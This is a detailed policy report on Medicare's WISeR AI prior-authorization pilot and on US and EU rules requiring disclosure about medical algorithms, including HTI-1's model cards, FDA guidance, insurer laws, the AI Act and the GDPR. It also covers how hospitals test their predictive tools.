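Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required approval before treatment. A pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) changed this in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for 13 services that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) considers prone to fraud or overuse. These include spinal injections for pain, a type of surgery for spinal fractures, and skin substitutes for wounds. One company handles each state. Doctors can ask it for approval first, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

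The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, requested the pilot's records in January 2026. It asked for contracts, payment terms and any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or invented information. CMS missed the legal deadlines, and EFF sued on 25 March. EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September and more than 800 others on 27 October. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) accompanied the second batch.

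The records confirm that the companies earn money from requests they deny, unless a patient wins on appeal. Their share is up to 20% of the savings, according to EFF's complaint. CMS says it guards against improper denials by linking pay to quality scores, but EFF found in the agency's reporting guide that a low score reduces pay by only 5% to 10%. A company that denies a $1,000 injection could earn $200, or $180 with the worst quality score, but would earn nothing directly by approving it. Even with the worst score, if half of such denials failed on appeal, the company would average $90 per denial. Hanson points out in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the contractors that normally process Medicare claims have no such incentive, because Medicare pays them for the cost of their reviews. The incentive doesn't prove that any company denied a request to get paid.

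The October batch also contained warning letters that CMS had sent to four of the six companies within three months of the start. Hanson describes the letters and the replies.

| Company and state | Date in 2026 | CMS's complaint | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the permitted three | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
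| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Online portal still not working after an extension to 5 February | None in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Said the problems were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix, Washington | 17 March | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of denials that raised questions | None in the release |

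CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments unless it submitted a plan to fix the problems. The company had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A high approval rate in Ohio during that period would therefore have been no evidence that the AI worked well.

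The letters show delays and poor administration, but Hanson notes that they don't establish whether patients lost care they needed. Other evidence suggests that some patients suffered while they waited. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. Doctors in Ohio told CMS about patients in severe pain whose operations they had to postpone. These reports come from doctors and hospitals that objected to the programme, and there is no comparison group to show how common such harm was.

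### Approval rates before and after human review

The best-known figures on WISeR come from the *Washington Post*, not from the released records. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first, and 84% after physicians at the contractor, Cohere Health, reviewed them. EFF's complaint, which predates the release of any records, cites the newspaper's March 2026 reports for these numbers. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* also attributes them to the newspaper's Intelligence service.

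Of every 100 requests, 62 passed the first step and physicians approved another 22, or 58% of the remaining 38. EFF treats this as a sign that the AI is denying care at a high rate. However, if the system approves clear cases and passes the others to a physician, nobody had yet denied those 38 requests. Physicians may have approved the 22 because the AI had failed to recognise good requests, or because doctors had sent missing documents in the meantime. The figures don't show which, or how many of the last 16 patients should have had their treatment.

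EFF also compares the Texas figures with Medicare Advantage, where insurers approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. That comparison is weak because the 92% includes partial approvals and covers many ordinary services, whereas CMS chose services for WISeR that it suspected were overused. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS centre in charge of the pilot, said the agency expected some difference from Medicare Advantage, particularly at the start. Cohere's chief medical officer expects approvals to rise as doctors learn what documents to send. But gaming could also raise approvals, and nobody could tell from the approval rate alone which had happened.

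Companies' own figures use different denominators. The head of Humata Health, the Oklahoma contractor, told KFF Health News that its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supports approval. That figure excludes every case where the company thinks the data doesn't support approval. *CMS WISeR Model*, by Innovaccer and the Ohio State Medical Association, reports 45,000 cases in Ohio since May, with about 22% dismissed, 15% awaiting records and 80% approved. Those shares total 117%, so the 80% presumably refers only to cases Innovaccer had decided.

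According to EFF, a 30 March status report in the released records shows that two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more requests than it approved. This supports CMS's concern about Virtix, but a count of denials, like an appeal rate, doesn't show how many were wrong.

CMS replies that a human always makes the final decision. In its description of the pilot, quoted in The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), CMS promises that "appropriately licensed clinicians" determine every recommendation not to pay. That text predates the October release and doesn't address the letters. Sutton told KFF Health News that the aim is to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care, and that the companies were clearing their payment backlogs. A CMS spokesperson said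 that poor performance would lead to corrective action, and the letters show that the agency did demand it.

A clinician's signature doesn't show how carefully the clinician checked the AI's work. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, yet received a denial that cited numbness. A doctor in Arizona requested an injection in a patient's neck and got a denial that referred to the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that the AI garbled or invented these details, while Humata's chief executive said he had heard of no such errors. A tired human reviewer could have made the same mistakes, so to find the cause, an auditor would need a log of what the software extracted from each record and what the clinician changed. EFF's index of the released records lists contracts, status reports, quality measures and the applications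 of 66 companies, but no such logs or results from tests of the AI's accuracy.

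## What does the law require developers and users to disclose?

EFF obtained the WISeR records under a general public records law. Laws written for medical algorithms mostly require developers to give documents to hospitals or regulators. Some entitle patients to the reasons for a decision, but few require anyone to publish test results. The most detailed US disclosure rule ends on 28 December 2026, and its closest European counterpart won't apply to most medical software until August 2028.

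### The 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for a Medicare programme that affects their payments. According to survey data cited in the Federal Register (2025), 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians had a certified system in 2021.

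ONC used this leverage in a rule called HTI-1, finalised in December 2023. From the start of 2025, a developer that supplied a predictive tool with certified software had to describe the tool under 31 headings, known as source attributes. The rule covered any model that had learned from training data, including logistic regressions as well as neural networks. The table summarises the list in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024).

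| Subject | Attributes | Examples | Could be marked "not available" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed and funded the tool, what its output means | 0 |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended patients, users and role in the decision | 0 |
| Cautions | 2 | Known risks, unsuitable settings | 0 |
| Development | 4 | Who was in the training data, whether race or sex is an input | 0 |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps taken to reduce bias | 0 |
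| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool elsewhere, and on which patients | 4 |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in test data, effects on patients' health | 3 |
| Monitoring | 4 | Validity and fairness in local data | 2 |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates or corrects the tool | 2 |
| Total | 31 | | 11 |

Under HTI-1, the 11 optional items included every test result from outside the developer's own data. Epic reported much better figures for its first sepsis model than outside researchers found. The rule would have let a developer in that position give only its own figures and mark the outside results as unavailable.

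The rule also let developers choose how to measure validity and fairness. The developer of a care-management score like Impact Pro could have compared predicted and actual costs by race and truthfully reported almost no gap. To see the problem, a reader would have had to notice, under another heading, that the score predicted cost rather than health needs.

Developers had to write the descriptions in plain language and keep them up to date, but only "a limited set of identified users" at the hospital had to be able to see them. Patients and outside researchers had no right to them. Developers also had to analyse each tool's risks under eight headings, including reliability, fairness, safety and privacy, and take steps to reduce those risks. They had to set policies for obtaining and using data, and post a summary of their risk and data practices online. The summary was the only part of the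 rule that served the public directly.

According to a later version of ONC's *Decision support interventions*, the duty also covered other companies' tools if the developer supplied them as part of its certified product. If a hospital built a tool itself or bought it separately, the record software only had to let staff enter the same information. This left a large gap because more than half of the hospitals with predictive tools had built some themselves.

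A developer that broke the rule could lose its certification, and with it any customers that needed certified software. But HTI-1 set no minimum for performance, so a developer could meet the disclosure requirement by accurately describing a model that performed poorly.

### The end of the HTI-1 duties

ONC released HTI-5, the rule that removes these duties, on 26 October 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule deletes the source attributes, the risk-management duties and the requirement to keep both up to date. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms that the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027. The removal of the source attributes is not among those exceptions, so developers must still supply them until 28 December.

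ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed 34 certification criteria for removal. The final rule removes only 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). ONC abandoned many of its planned cuts but went ahead with this one. It expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion.

The law firm Reed Smith notes that the proposal justified the removal by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) adds two reasons from the final rule: compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the removal.

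Other rules are a weak substitute for this disclosure requirement. The FDA doesn't review many of the predictive tools in health records, and the discrimination rule applies to hospitals, which often depend on developers for the information they need to comply. Hospitals can still demand all 31 items in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small hospital has little power to insist.

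### When a clinician can review the basis

US law treats most software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's final guidance from January, interprets that exclusion, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

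1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern from a device such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

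Under the fourth condition, the FDA looks for information that a clinician can use and doesn't require an interpretable model. The developer should explain the tool's purpose and inputs, how the algorithm works, what data were used to build and test it, and what clinical studies found. Each recommendation should come with the relevant facts about the patient and a warning if data are missing or unusual. A neural network could in principle meet this condition even though nobody could follow its calculations.

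For example, the exclusion covers a program that compares a patient's diagnosis and allergies with a treatment guideline and lists the recommended drugs, because the doctor can read the guideline and disagree. A program that searches a patient's record for signs of sepsis or stroke and sounds an alarm is a regulated device, because a clinician who must act within minutes has no time to review the basis for the alarm. Software that looks for bleeding on a head CT fails the first condition, no matter how well its output is explained.

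The January guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version. The FDA used to treat software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. It now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Congress hasn't changed the law, so the agency can withdraw this policy.

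The exclusion depends on what the developer intends, but clinicians may not act as intended, as the Michigan trial of heat maps showed. Developers generally decide for themselves whether their software qualifies, without filing anything with the FDA. The fourth condition gives them a reason to explain their tools to clinicians, but nobody routinely checks whether the explanations are accurate.

Another exclusion, which has no such condition, covers software for the administrative support of a health care facility. The law's examples include managing the health of populations and using past claims to predict future use of care. These examples closely describe the care-management score, which affected who received extra help but did not recommend any treatment.

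Tools that advise patients directly don't meet the third condition. FDA says its existing digital health policies still apply to device software intended for patients or caregivers.

### What device makers must publish

Makers of regulated devices tell the FDA much more than they tell the public. Most AI devices reach the US market by a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker must either provide a summary, which the FDA posts online, or promise to send its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks. The summary describes the device, its intended use and any tests that support the claim of equivalence. For new kinds of devices and the highest-risk devices, the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind its decision.

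None of these documents has to include the model's weights, its code or the test patients' records. A maker's summary also doesn't have to report accuracy separately by race or sex. In January 2025 the FDA published nonbinding draft guidance recommending that makers of AI devices provide a model card and results for important groups of patients.

Once a device is on sale, its maker must report certain malfunctions, as well as deaths and serious injuries the device may have caused. The FDA puts these reports in a public database. This system works better for a broken pump than for a model that misses disease slightly more often in one group, because no single missed case reveals the pattern. A company that sells a device without the required authorisation or fails to file reports can face warning letters, seizure of its products or a court order.

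### The duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money, including most hospitals and many insurers. In 2024 HHS added a rule, 45 CFR 92.210, on tools that support decisions about patient care. It covers both automated and non-automated tools, from neural networks to published equations for estimating kidney function.

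Since 1 May 2025, these organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. They don't have to publish anything, tell patients or run any particular test. If someone complains, HHS investigators can ask for records and will consider the organisation's size, how it evaluated the tool and what the developer told it about possible bias. An organisation that refuses to correct a violation can lose its federal funding, and patients can also sue.

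A hospital following this duty would have easily found the race multiplier in the old kidney equation. The duty is less useful when bias comes from the label. A hospital would have had to examine the care-management score because it used age and sex, but none of its inputs pointed to race. The duty doesn't seem to cover a chest X-ray model whose only input is the image, even though networks can infer race from a scan.

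A general ban on discrimination through such tools still applies. It is hard to enforce against unintended disparities, and in April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against them. HTI-5 also makes compliance harder. HTI-1 required developers to state whether a tool used race, sex or age, which the hospital needs to know. After 28 December, a hospital whose supplier won't answer may be able to argue that it made a reasonable effort by asking.

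### Insurers' decisions

Federal rules in force since January 2024 require Medicare Advantage insurers to decide each case on the patient's own circumstances. A physician or another suitable professional must review any denial based on medical need. In February 2024, the Medicare agency, CMS, told insurers they could use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient would need care, but couldn't stop paying for a nursing facility based on that prediction alone. Insurers must also publish any coverage criteria of their own. CMS can fine insurers that break its rules or stop them from enrolling new members.

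Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers, Medicaid programmes and insurers on the federal marketplace have had to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorization for anything other than a drug. They must also post yearly figures on approvals, denials, successful appeals and waiting times, with the first set due by 31 March 2026. They don't have to report whether AI was involved, and the figures, like the approval rates in the WISeR pilot, can't show how many denials were wrong.

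California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, applies to state-regulated health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software must use the patient's own clinical information, not only group data. Only a physician or another licensed professional with relevant expertise may decide that care isn't necessary, and the software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on those grounds.

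An insurer's written policies must describe how it uses and oversees the software, and patients and the public can request these policies. The insurer must let state regulators inspect the software. It must also periodically review the software's performance, but the law doesn't require it to publish the results. Older California law entitles patients to the clinical reasons for a denial and the criteria behind it. Regulators can fine insurers, and a wilful violation by a health plan can be a crime.

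The ban on delay could be important, but it isn't clear whether it covers software that approves some requests immediately and leaves the rest waiting for a human reviewer. SB 1120 also has limited reach. Federal law governs Medicare Advantage and largely exempts employers' self-funded plans from state insurance rules, so the California law wouldn't have helped the families suing UnitedHealth even if they had lived in the state.

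Other states have passed similar laws. Since September 2025, Texas has barred companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make all or part of a decision to deny treatment. The state's insurance commissioner can inspect the systems these companies use. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial based on medical need.

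### Telling patients that AI was involved

California and Texas also require some clinicians to tell patients about AI. Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a clinic that sends a patient clinical information written by generative AI must label it as AI-generated and explain how to reach a human. This doesn't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Medical boards and the state's health facility regulator enforce the law.

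Since January 2026, health care providers in Texas have had to tell patients when they use AI in their care. They must do so by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The state's attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that the provider can't correct. Patients learn from this notice that AI was used, but not how accurate it is or whether it performs worse for people like them.

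Federal action could block or override these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, since that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. According to KFF, Congress was still considering AI legislation in May 2026.

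Insurance rules such as SB 1120 may be safer from being overridden by federal law than laws on clinicians' notices. Under the McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute doesn't override state insurance regulation unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. A general federal law against state AI rules might therefore leave SB 1120 in place unless Congress expressly included insurers.

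### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. Medical software is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Annex III lists other high-risk uses, including deciding who is eligible for public health services, assessing risk and setting prices for health insurance, and triaging emergency patients.

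Article 13 requires developers to give hospitals and other users instructions covering a system's purpose, tested accuracy, known risks, input data and maintenance. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how the system performs for particular groups. This list resembles the one in HTI-1, but Article 13 also requires the system itself to be designed to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly. The Act doesn't specify how transparent that is, so it doesn't clearly exclude a black box with good documentation.

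The Act has stronger enforcement than HTI-1 did. Authorities can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They can demand the developer's documents and training data, and its source code if other ways of checking the system have proved insufficient. They must protect trade secrets, so patients and outside researchers don't see this material.

Article 86 lets patients ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of a decision if the organisation relied on a high-risk system and the decision significantly harms their health, safety or basic rights. The right covers only the uses in Annex III, such as when an authority relies on an AI's advice to refuse someone a public health service. A patient whose tumour an AI missed on a scan generally couldn't request an explanation under this article.

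The EU's medical device regulation already requires manufacturers to keep a technical file, evaluate clinical evidence and monitor their products. The AI Act lets them combine these documents with the ones it requires and have one outside body assess both. Little of this information reaches the public, because device law requires a published summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, and most diagnostic software is in a lower class.

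The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III uses in August 2026 and to medical devices in August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as eligibility for public health services | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under other EU safety laws, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

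Systems already on sale when the duties start are mostly exempt until their developers significantly change the design, so a hospital could use an older model for years without receiving the new instructions. The start date for Article 86 is less certain. A patient might argue that it already applies because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the postponed rules to define which systems are high-risk.

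Article 13 may never apply directly to most medical AI. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, so that requirements for AI would come through device law instead. If the EU adopts this proposal, what developers must tell hospitals will depend on rules that the Commission has not yet written.

### Explaining an automated decision when a company claims secrecy

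The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to information about some automated decisions. The leading ruling, Case C-203/22, arose after a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had found her credit too weak. She asked the credit company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had reached that result. The company gave her information suggesting that her credit was good and cited trade secrecy for withholding more.

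On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that such a company must give the person a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to their data. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested that a company might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

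This approach avoids some of the problems with post-hoc explanations. Shapley values couldn't distinguish the two invented sepsis models, but comparing their predictions for the same patient with typical blood pressure would have. The company only has to run its model again with one fact changed, so the answer accurately shows how the model responds to that change. It doesn't show what would happen if several facts changed together, and the company may choose a change that makes the model look good.

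The court also held that trade secrecy doesn't automatically defeat such a request. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. That may not include the formula. National law can't exclude all trade secrets from disclosure in advance.

The right has applied since May 2018, and a company normally has one month to answer a request. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. But the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. In an earlier case, the court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A patient could therefore use the ruling against an insurer that almost always followed a score,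 but much less easily against a hospital whose doctor considered a model's advice along with other evidence.

### Documents, reasons and test results

The table compares what each rule requires and where it stands in December 2026.

| Rule | Who tells whom | Documents about the system | Reasons for one decision | Test results | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 | Developer tells selected hospital staff | Yes | No | Developer's own, and outside results if available | Ends 28 December 2026 |
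| FDA exclusion for decision software | Developer tells clinicians | Yes | Basis of each recommendation | Summary of studies | In force, as a condition of the exclusion |
| FDA device review | Maker tells the FDA, with a summary for the public | Yes | No | Yes, mostly to the FDA | In force |
| Section 1557 | Hospital or insurer answers investigators | On request | No | No set test | In force |
| California insurance law, including SB 1120 | Insurer tells regulators, patients and the public | Yes | Yes, to patients | Internal reviews | In force |
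| AI Act, Article 13 | Developer tells hospitals and other users | Yes | Help in interpreting outputs | Yes | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | User tells the person affected | No | Yes | No | Start date disputable |
| GDPR, as read in C-203/22 | Organisation tells the person affected | No | Yes, if the decision was automated | No | In force |

Different kinds of disclosure can expose different faults. Documents can show that a score predicts cost when the hospital wants to predict health, or that nobody tested an alert on young patients. They can't reveal a mistake the developer hasn't noticed, such as the coding errors in Arkansas.

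The reasons given for a decision can reveal factual errors in a single case, like the one the radiologist in Oklahoma found in a denial, but they may not reveal disparities between groups of patients. A patient turned away from a care-management programme in 2019 could have been told, truthfully and completely, that her predicted costs were too low, without learning that white patients with the same score were healthier.

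Test results can show such differences if they are reported separately for each group and measure the outcome that matters to patients. HTI-1 and Article 13 come closest to requiring this, but HTI-1 let developers choose the measure, and Article 13 requires group results only "when appropriate". No rule in the table requires anyone to publish how a tool performs on patients at the hospital that uses it.

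## Who checks medical AI in practice, and do they use what is disclosed?

Most US hospitals with predictive tools say they test at least some of them on their own patients, but independent hospitals do far less testing than those in large systems. It is harder to tell whether anyone reads what developers disclose, because apparently nobody tracked how many people read the disclosures while disclosure was compulsory.

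### How many hospitals test their tools

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey of 2,425 hospitals and reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, but only 44% had tested them for bias. Testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. In a University of Minnesota brief, Nong warns of a growing divide between hospitals that can design and check their own models and those that buy "off the shelf" products, which may not suit their patients.

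*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports newer figures from the next round of the same survey, which ran from April to September 2024. Of the hospitals with predictive tools, 82% had tested at least a few of them for accuracy and 74% for bias. A hospital that tested one tool out of twenty would count towards those figures, so the table shows the share that had tested all or most of their tools.

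| Hospitals with predictive tools | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 | Monitoring after launch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% | 58% |
| In a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% | 38% |
| Customers of the leading record supplier | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other suppliers | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% | 49% |
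| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 59% | 41% | 47% | 47% |

Testing increased over a single year, but mostly at hospitals that belonged to hospital systems or used the leading supplier's software. Independent hospitals made no clear progress. Their rate of accuracy testing fell slightly, but this could be due to chance, because only 37% of them used predictive tools and the figures therefore cover fewer than 200 hospitals.

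These are hospitals' own reports, usually from the chief information officer, and the survey didn't cover what the tests involved. A test at another hospital in the same system also counted. In 2024, 15% of hospitals didn't know whether they had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether they had tested them for bias. The survey's example of a bias test was comparing false positives between groups. A hospital that tested the care-management score this way, with high cost as the outcome, could have reported testing for bias and still missed the racial bias.

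California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, found less checking in an inquiry that began in August 2022. Many of the hospitals he questioned relied on suppliers' assurances that their tools were unbiased, and said they couldn't see how the suppliers had built the tools. Some had removed race from the data but reported no test of whether this affected bias. The California Department of Justice (2026) letter describing these findings gives no counts, and practice may have improved since the inquiry began.

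### What device makers publish

A hospital that can't test a regulated device itself can look up the maker's public summary, but most summaries contain little about the AI. A 2025 review, *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, scored the summaries of about 1,000 devices on 17 items, such as the training data, the patients' demographics and the model's accuracy. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the devices had no reported clinical study, and more than half had no reported performance measure.

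In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles for good machine learning practice, including that users should get clear information. Summaries published afterwards scored about 0.9 points higher, but most of the 17 items were still missing. The principles may have helped, or makers may have been improving anyway.

Craige, the founder of Precoh, cites a similar finding in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*. In a 2025 analysis, most summaries for devices cleared by the 510(k) route lacked details of study design, number of patients or their demographics. Craige adds that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of cleared AI devices. By the end of 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 such devices.

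A maker may have done more testing than a thin public summary shows, since the FDA sees much more than the public does. A hospital can ask the maker for the missing details before buying. But many predictive tools in health records aren't regulated devices and have no FDA summary. For tools supplied with certified record software, the closest equivalent was the list of 31 source attributes, often called a model card.

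### The dispute over model cards

When ONC proposed dropping the model cards in December 2025, it argued in the Federal Register that clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them. It said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one, or that the cards had led any hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one locally. ONC had originally forecast that the cards would save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose better sepsis models, but it now believed those benefits weren't appearing.

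ONC also accepted developers' complaints that the duty held back innovation and applied to suppliers of certified record software but not to other companies selling similar AI. In the final rule, ONC added that other regulators were responsible for the safety of algorithms.

ONC expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, which Pennic explains is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely. The proposal estimated that the changes to decision-support tools alone, which included some besides the model cards, would save $6.8 million to $58.4 million a year across 232 products. That is 211 to 1,812 hours of work per product a year, or about $29,000 to $252,000 at $139 an hour. The range is wide because the low estimate assumes that developers spend no time updating model cards and risk documents, while the high one assumes 1,370 hours a year.

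Keeping the requirements for ten years would cost developers $584 million by the highest estimate. A fifth of the $3 billion benefit that ONC had forecast for sepsis would cover that cost. The forecast was a maximum and may have been far too optimistic, but the economic case for removing the requirements still depends much more on the cards having almost no benefit than on their cost.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which represents specialists in health data, replied that ONC was considering the wrong readers. AMIA (2026) said that health systems' AI committees request and review model cards when they consider a purchase, then advise clinicians on how to use the tool. Its physician members said they might not always read a card but would distrust a tool that didn't have one. AMIA also objected that the requirement had been in force for less than a year and that developers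 had already paid to set up the cards. It asked what searches or monitoring supported ONC's claim to have found no evidence of benefit.

ONC is probably right that few clinicians read the cards while treating patients, and AMIA largely concedes this. But ONC's evidence came from a letter by the EHR Association, which represents the record-software companies that paid for the cards. The association later said it was pleased that the final rule adopted a number of its recommendations (EHR Association, 2026). The claim about administrators rests only on a lack of public evidence. The annual hospital survey, which ONC's parent department funds, could have included a question about whether anyone used the cards.

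The commenters have good evidence that the readers they describe exist. In the survey that Chang and colleagues analysed, 66% of hospitals with predictive tools had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating them. There is also evidence that people want the information. The California Department of Justice reports that about 90% of more than 150 respondents to a survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, rated transparency as important. AMIA cites an American Medical Association survey in which 72% of physicians said performance and validation data would be useful.

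Neither survey measured whether anyone used a model card. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide for academic medical centres, makes the source attributes a required item when a hospital considers a clinical AI tool. It says several major centres have adopted the format, but gives no evidence. Bonta's inquiry began before the cards existed, so it supports the need for them but can't show whether they worked. Neither side seems to have identified a hospital that rejected or fixed a tool because of a card, and ONC ended the requirement without finding out whether any hospital had.

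A model card may also be wrong. Bonta's letter cites a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI company over false claims about its products. Bonta argues that poor cards should be improved, but a hospital would still need to test the claims that matter most.

### Testing before and after launch

Before launch, a hospital can run a tool silently on its own patients, as Tufts did with the sepsis model. Such checks are worthwhile for administrative tools too. The University of California San Francisco examined an algorithm that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that clinics could double-book their slots, and found that poor and marginalised patients were double-booked more often. In 2024, 67% of hospitals with predictive tools used them for scheduling, up from 51% a year earlier.

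Few hospitals have published what such tests cost. At Stanford, an audit of two models that identify patients who may need to discuss end-of-life care took 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months. At $139 an hour, the rate ONC assumes for developers' staff, that time would cost about $16,000, or $8,000 per model. Auditing 20 models at the same pace would take 1,150 hours, more than half of one employee's working year. A hospital without Stanford's data specialists would probably need longer, and an updated model may need another audit.

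Hospitals can keep checking a tool's sensitivity and false alarms in each patient group while it is in use. Nonalgorithmic recommends also recording how often staff override alerts or reverse the tool's decisions, and how long each review takes. Override counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because staff may override a correct alert. AHA's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) advises hospitals to standardise their measures and run AI governance centrally, which would avoid duplicated work.

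Local testing is worth doing because it has found serious faults. The surveys count the hospitals that test, but they don't record what those hospitals changed afterwards or whether patients did better.

### Outside laboratories and voluntary guidance

Independent laboratories could spare hospitals from repeating the same tests. A laboratory with records from several health systems could test a tool once and publish the results for each group of patients. CHAI has promoted this idea, and Dandelion's plan to run developers' algorithms on its own data was a version of it. A laboratory could also pool enough records to study groups that have few patients at any one hospital.

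A model that did well in a laboratory would still need local checks, because it may need a different cut-off at each hospital, as Epic's second sepsis model did. Laboratories would also need protection from commercial pressure, since a developer that pays for a test and chooses the laboratory can pick a lenient one. There is still little public evidence on whether laboratory testing makes tools safer.

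In September 2025 CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on using AI responsibly. They recommend that hospitals put named people in charge of AI, check tools for bias, monitor them after launch, train staff and report safety incidents confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it without losing accreditation. It could have more effect if the Joint Commission required parts of it for accreditation.

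According to Bonta's letter, 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, have tried CHAI's own model card, which shows some demand for cards without a federal mandate. But large systems can already afford to investigate what they buy, and developers can decline to fill in a voluntary card.

### Purchase contracts

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals that write the source attributes into their contracts require them again with every model update. Past failures suggest other useful terms. The hospital could require the supplier to state exactly what the model predicts, give notice before changing it, let the hospital export every score with its time and model version, and allow the hospital to publish its own test results.

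A contract can be stricter than HTI-1 was, because a buyer can refuse to pay until the developer supplies outside test results. But the buyer needs enough bargaining power to insist on this and someone able to judge the results.

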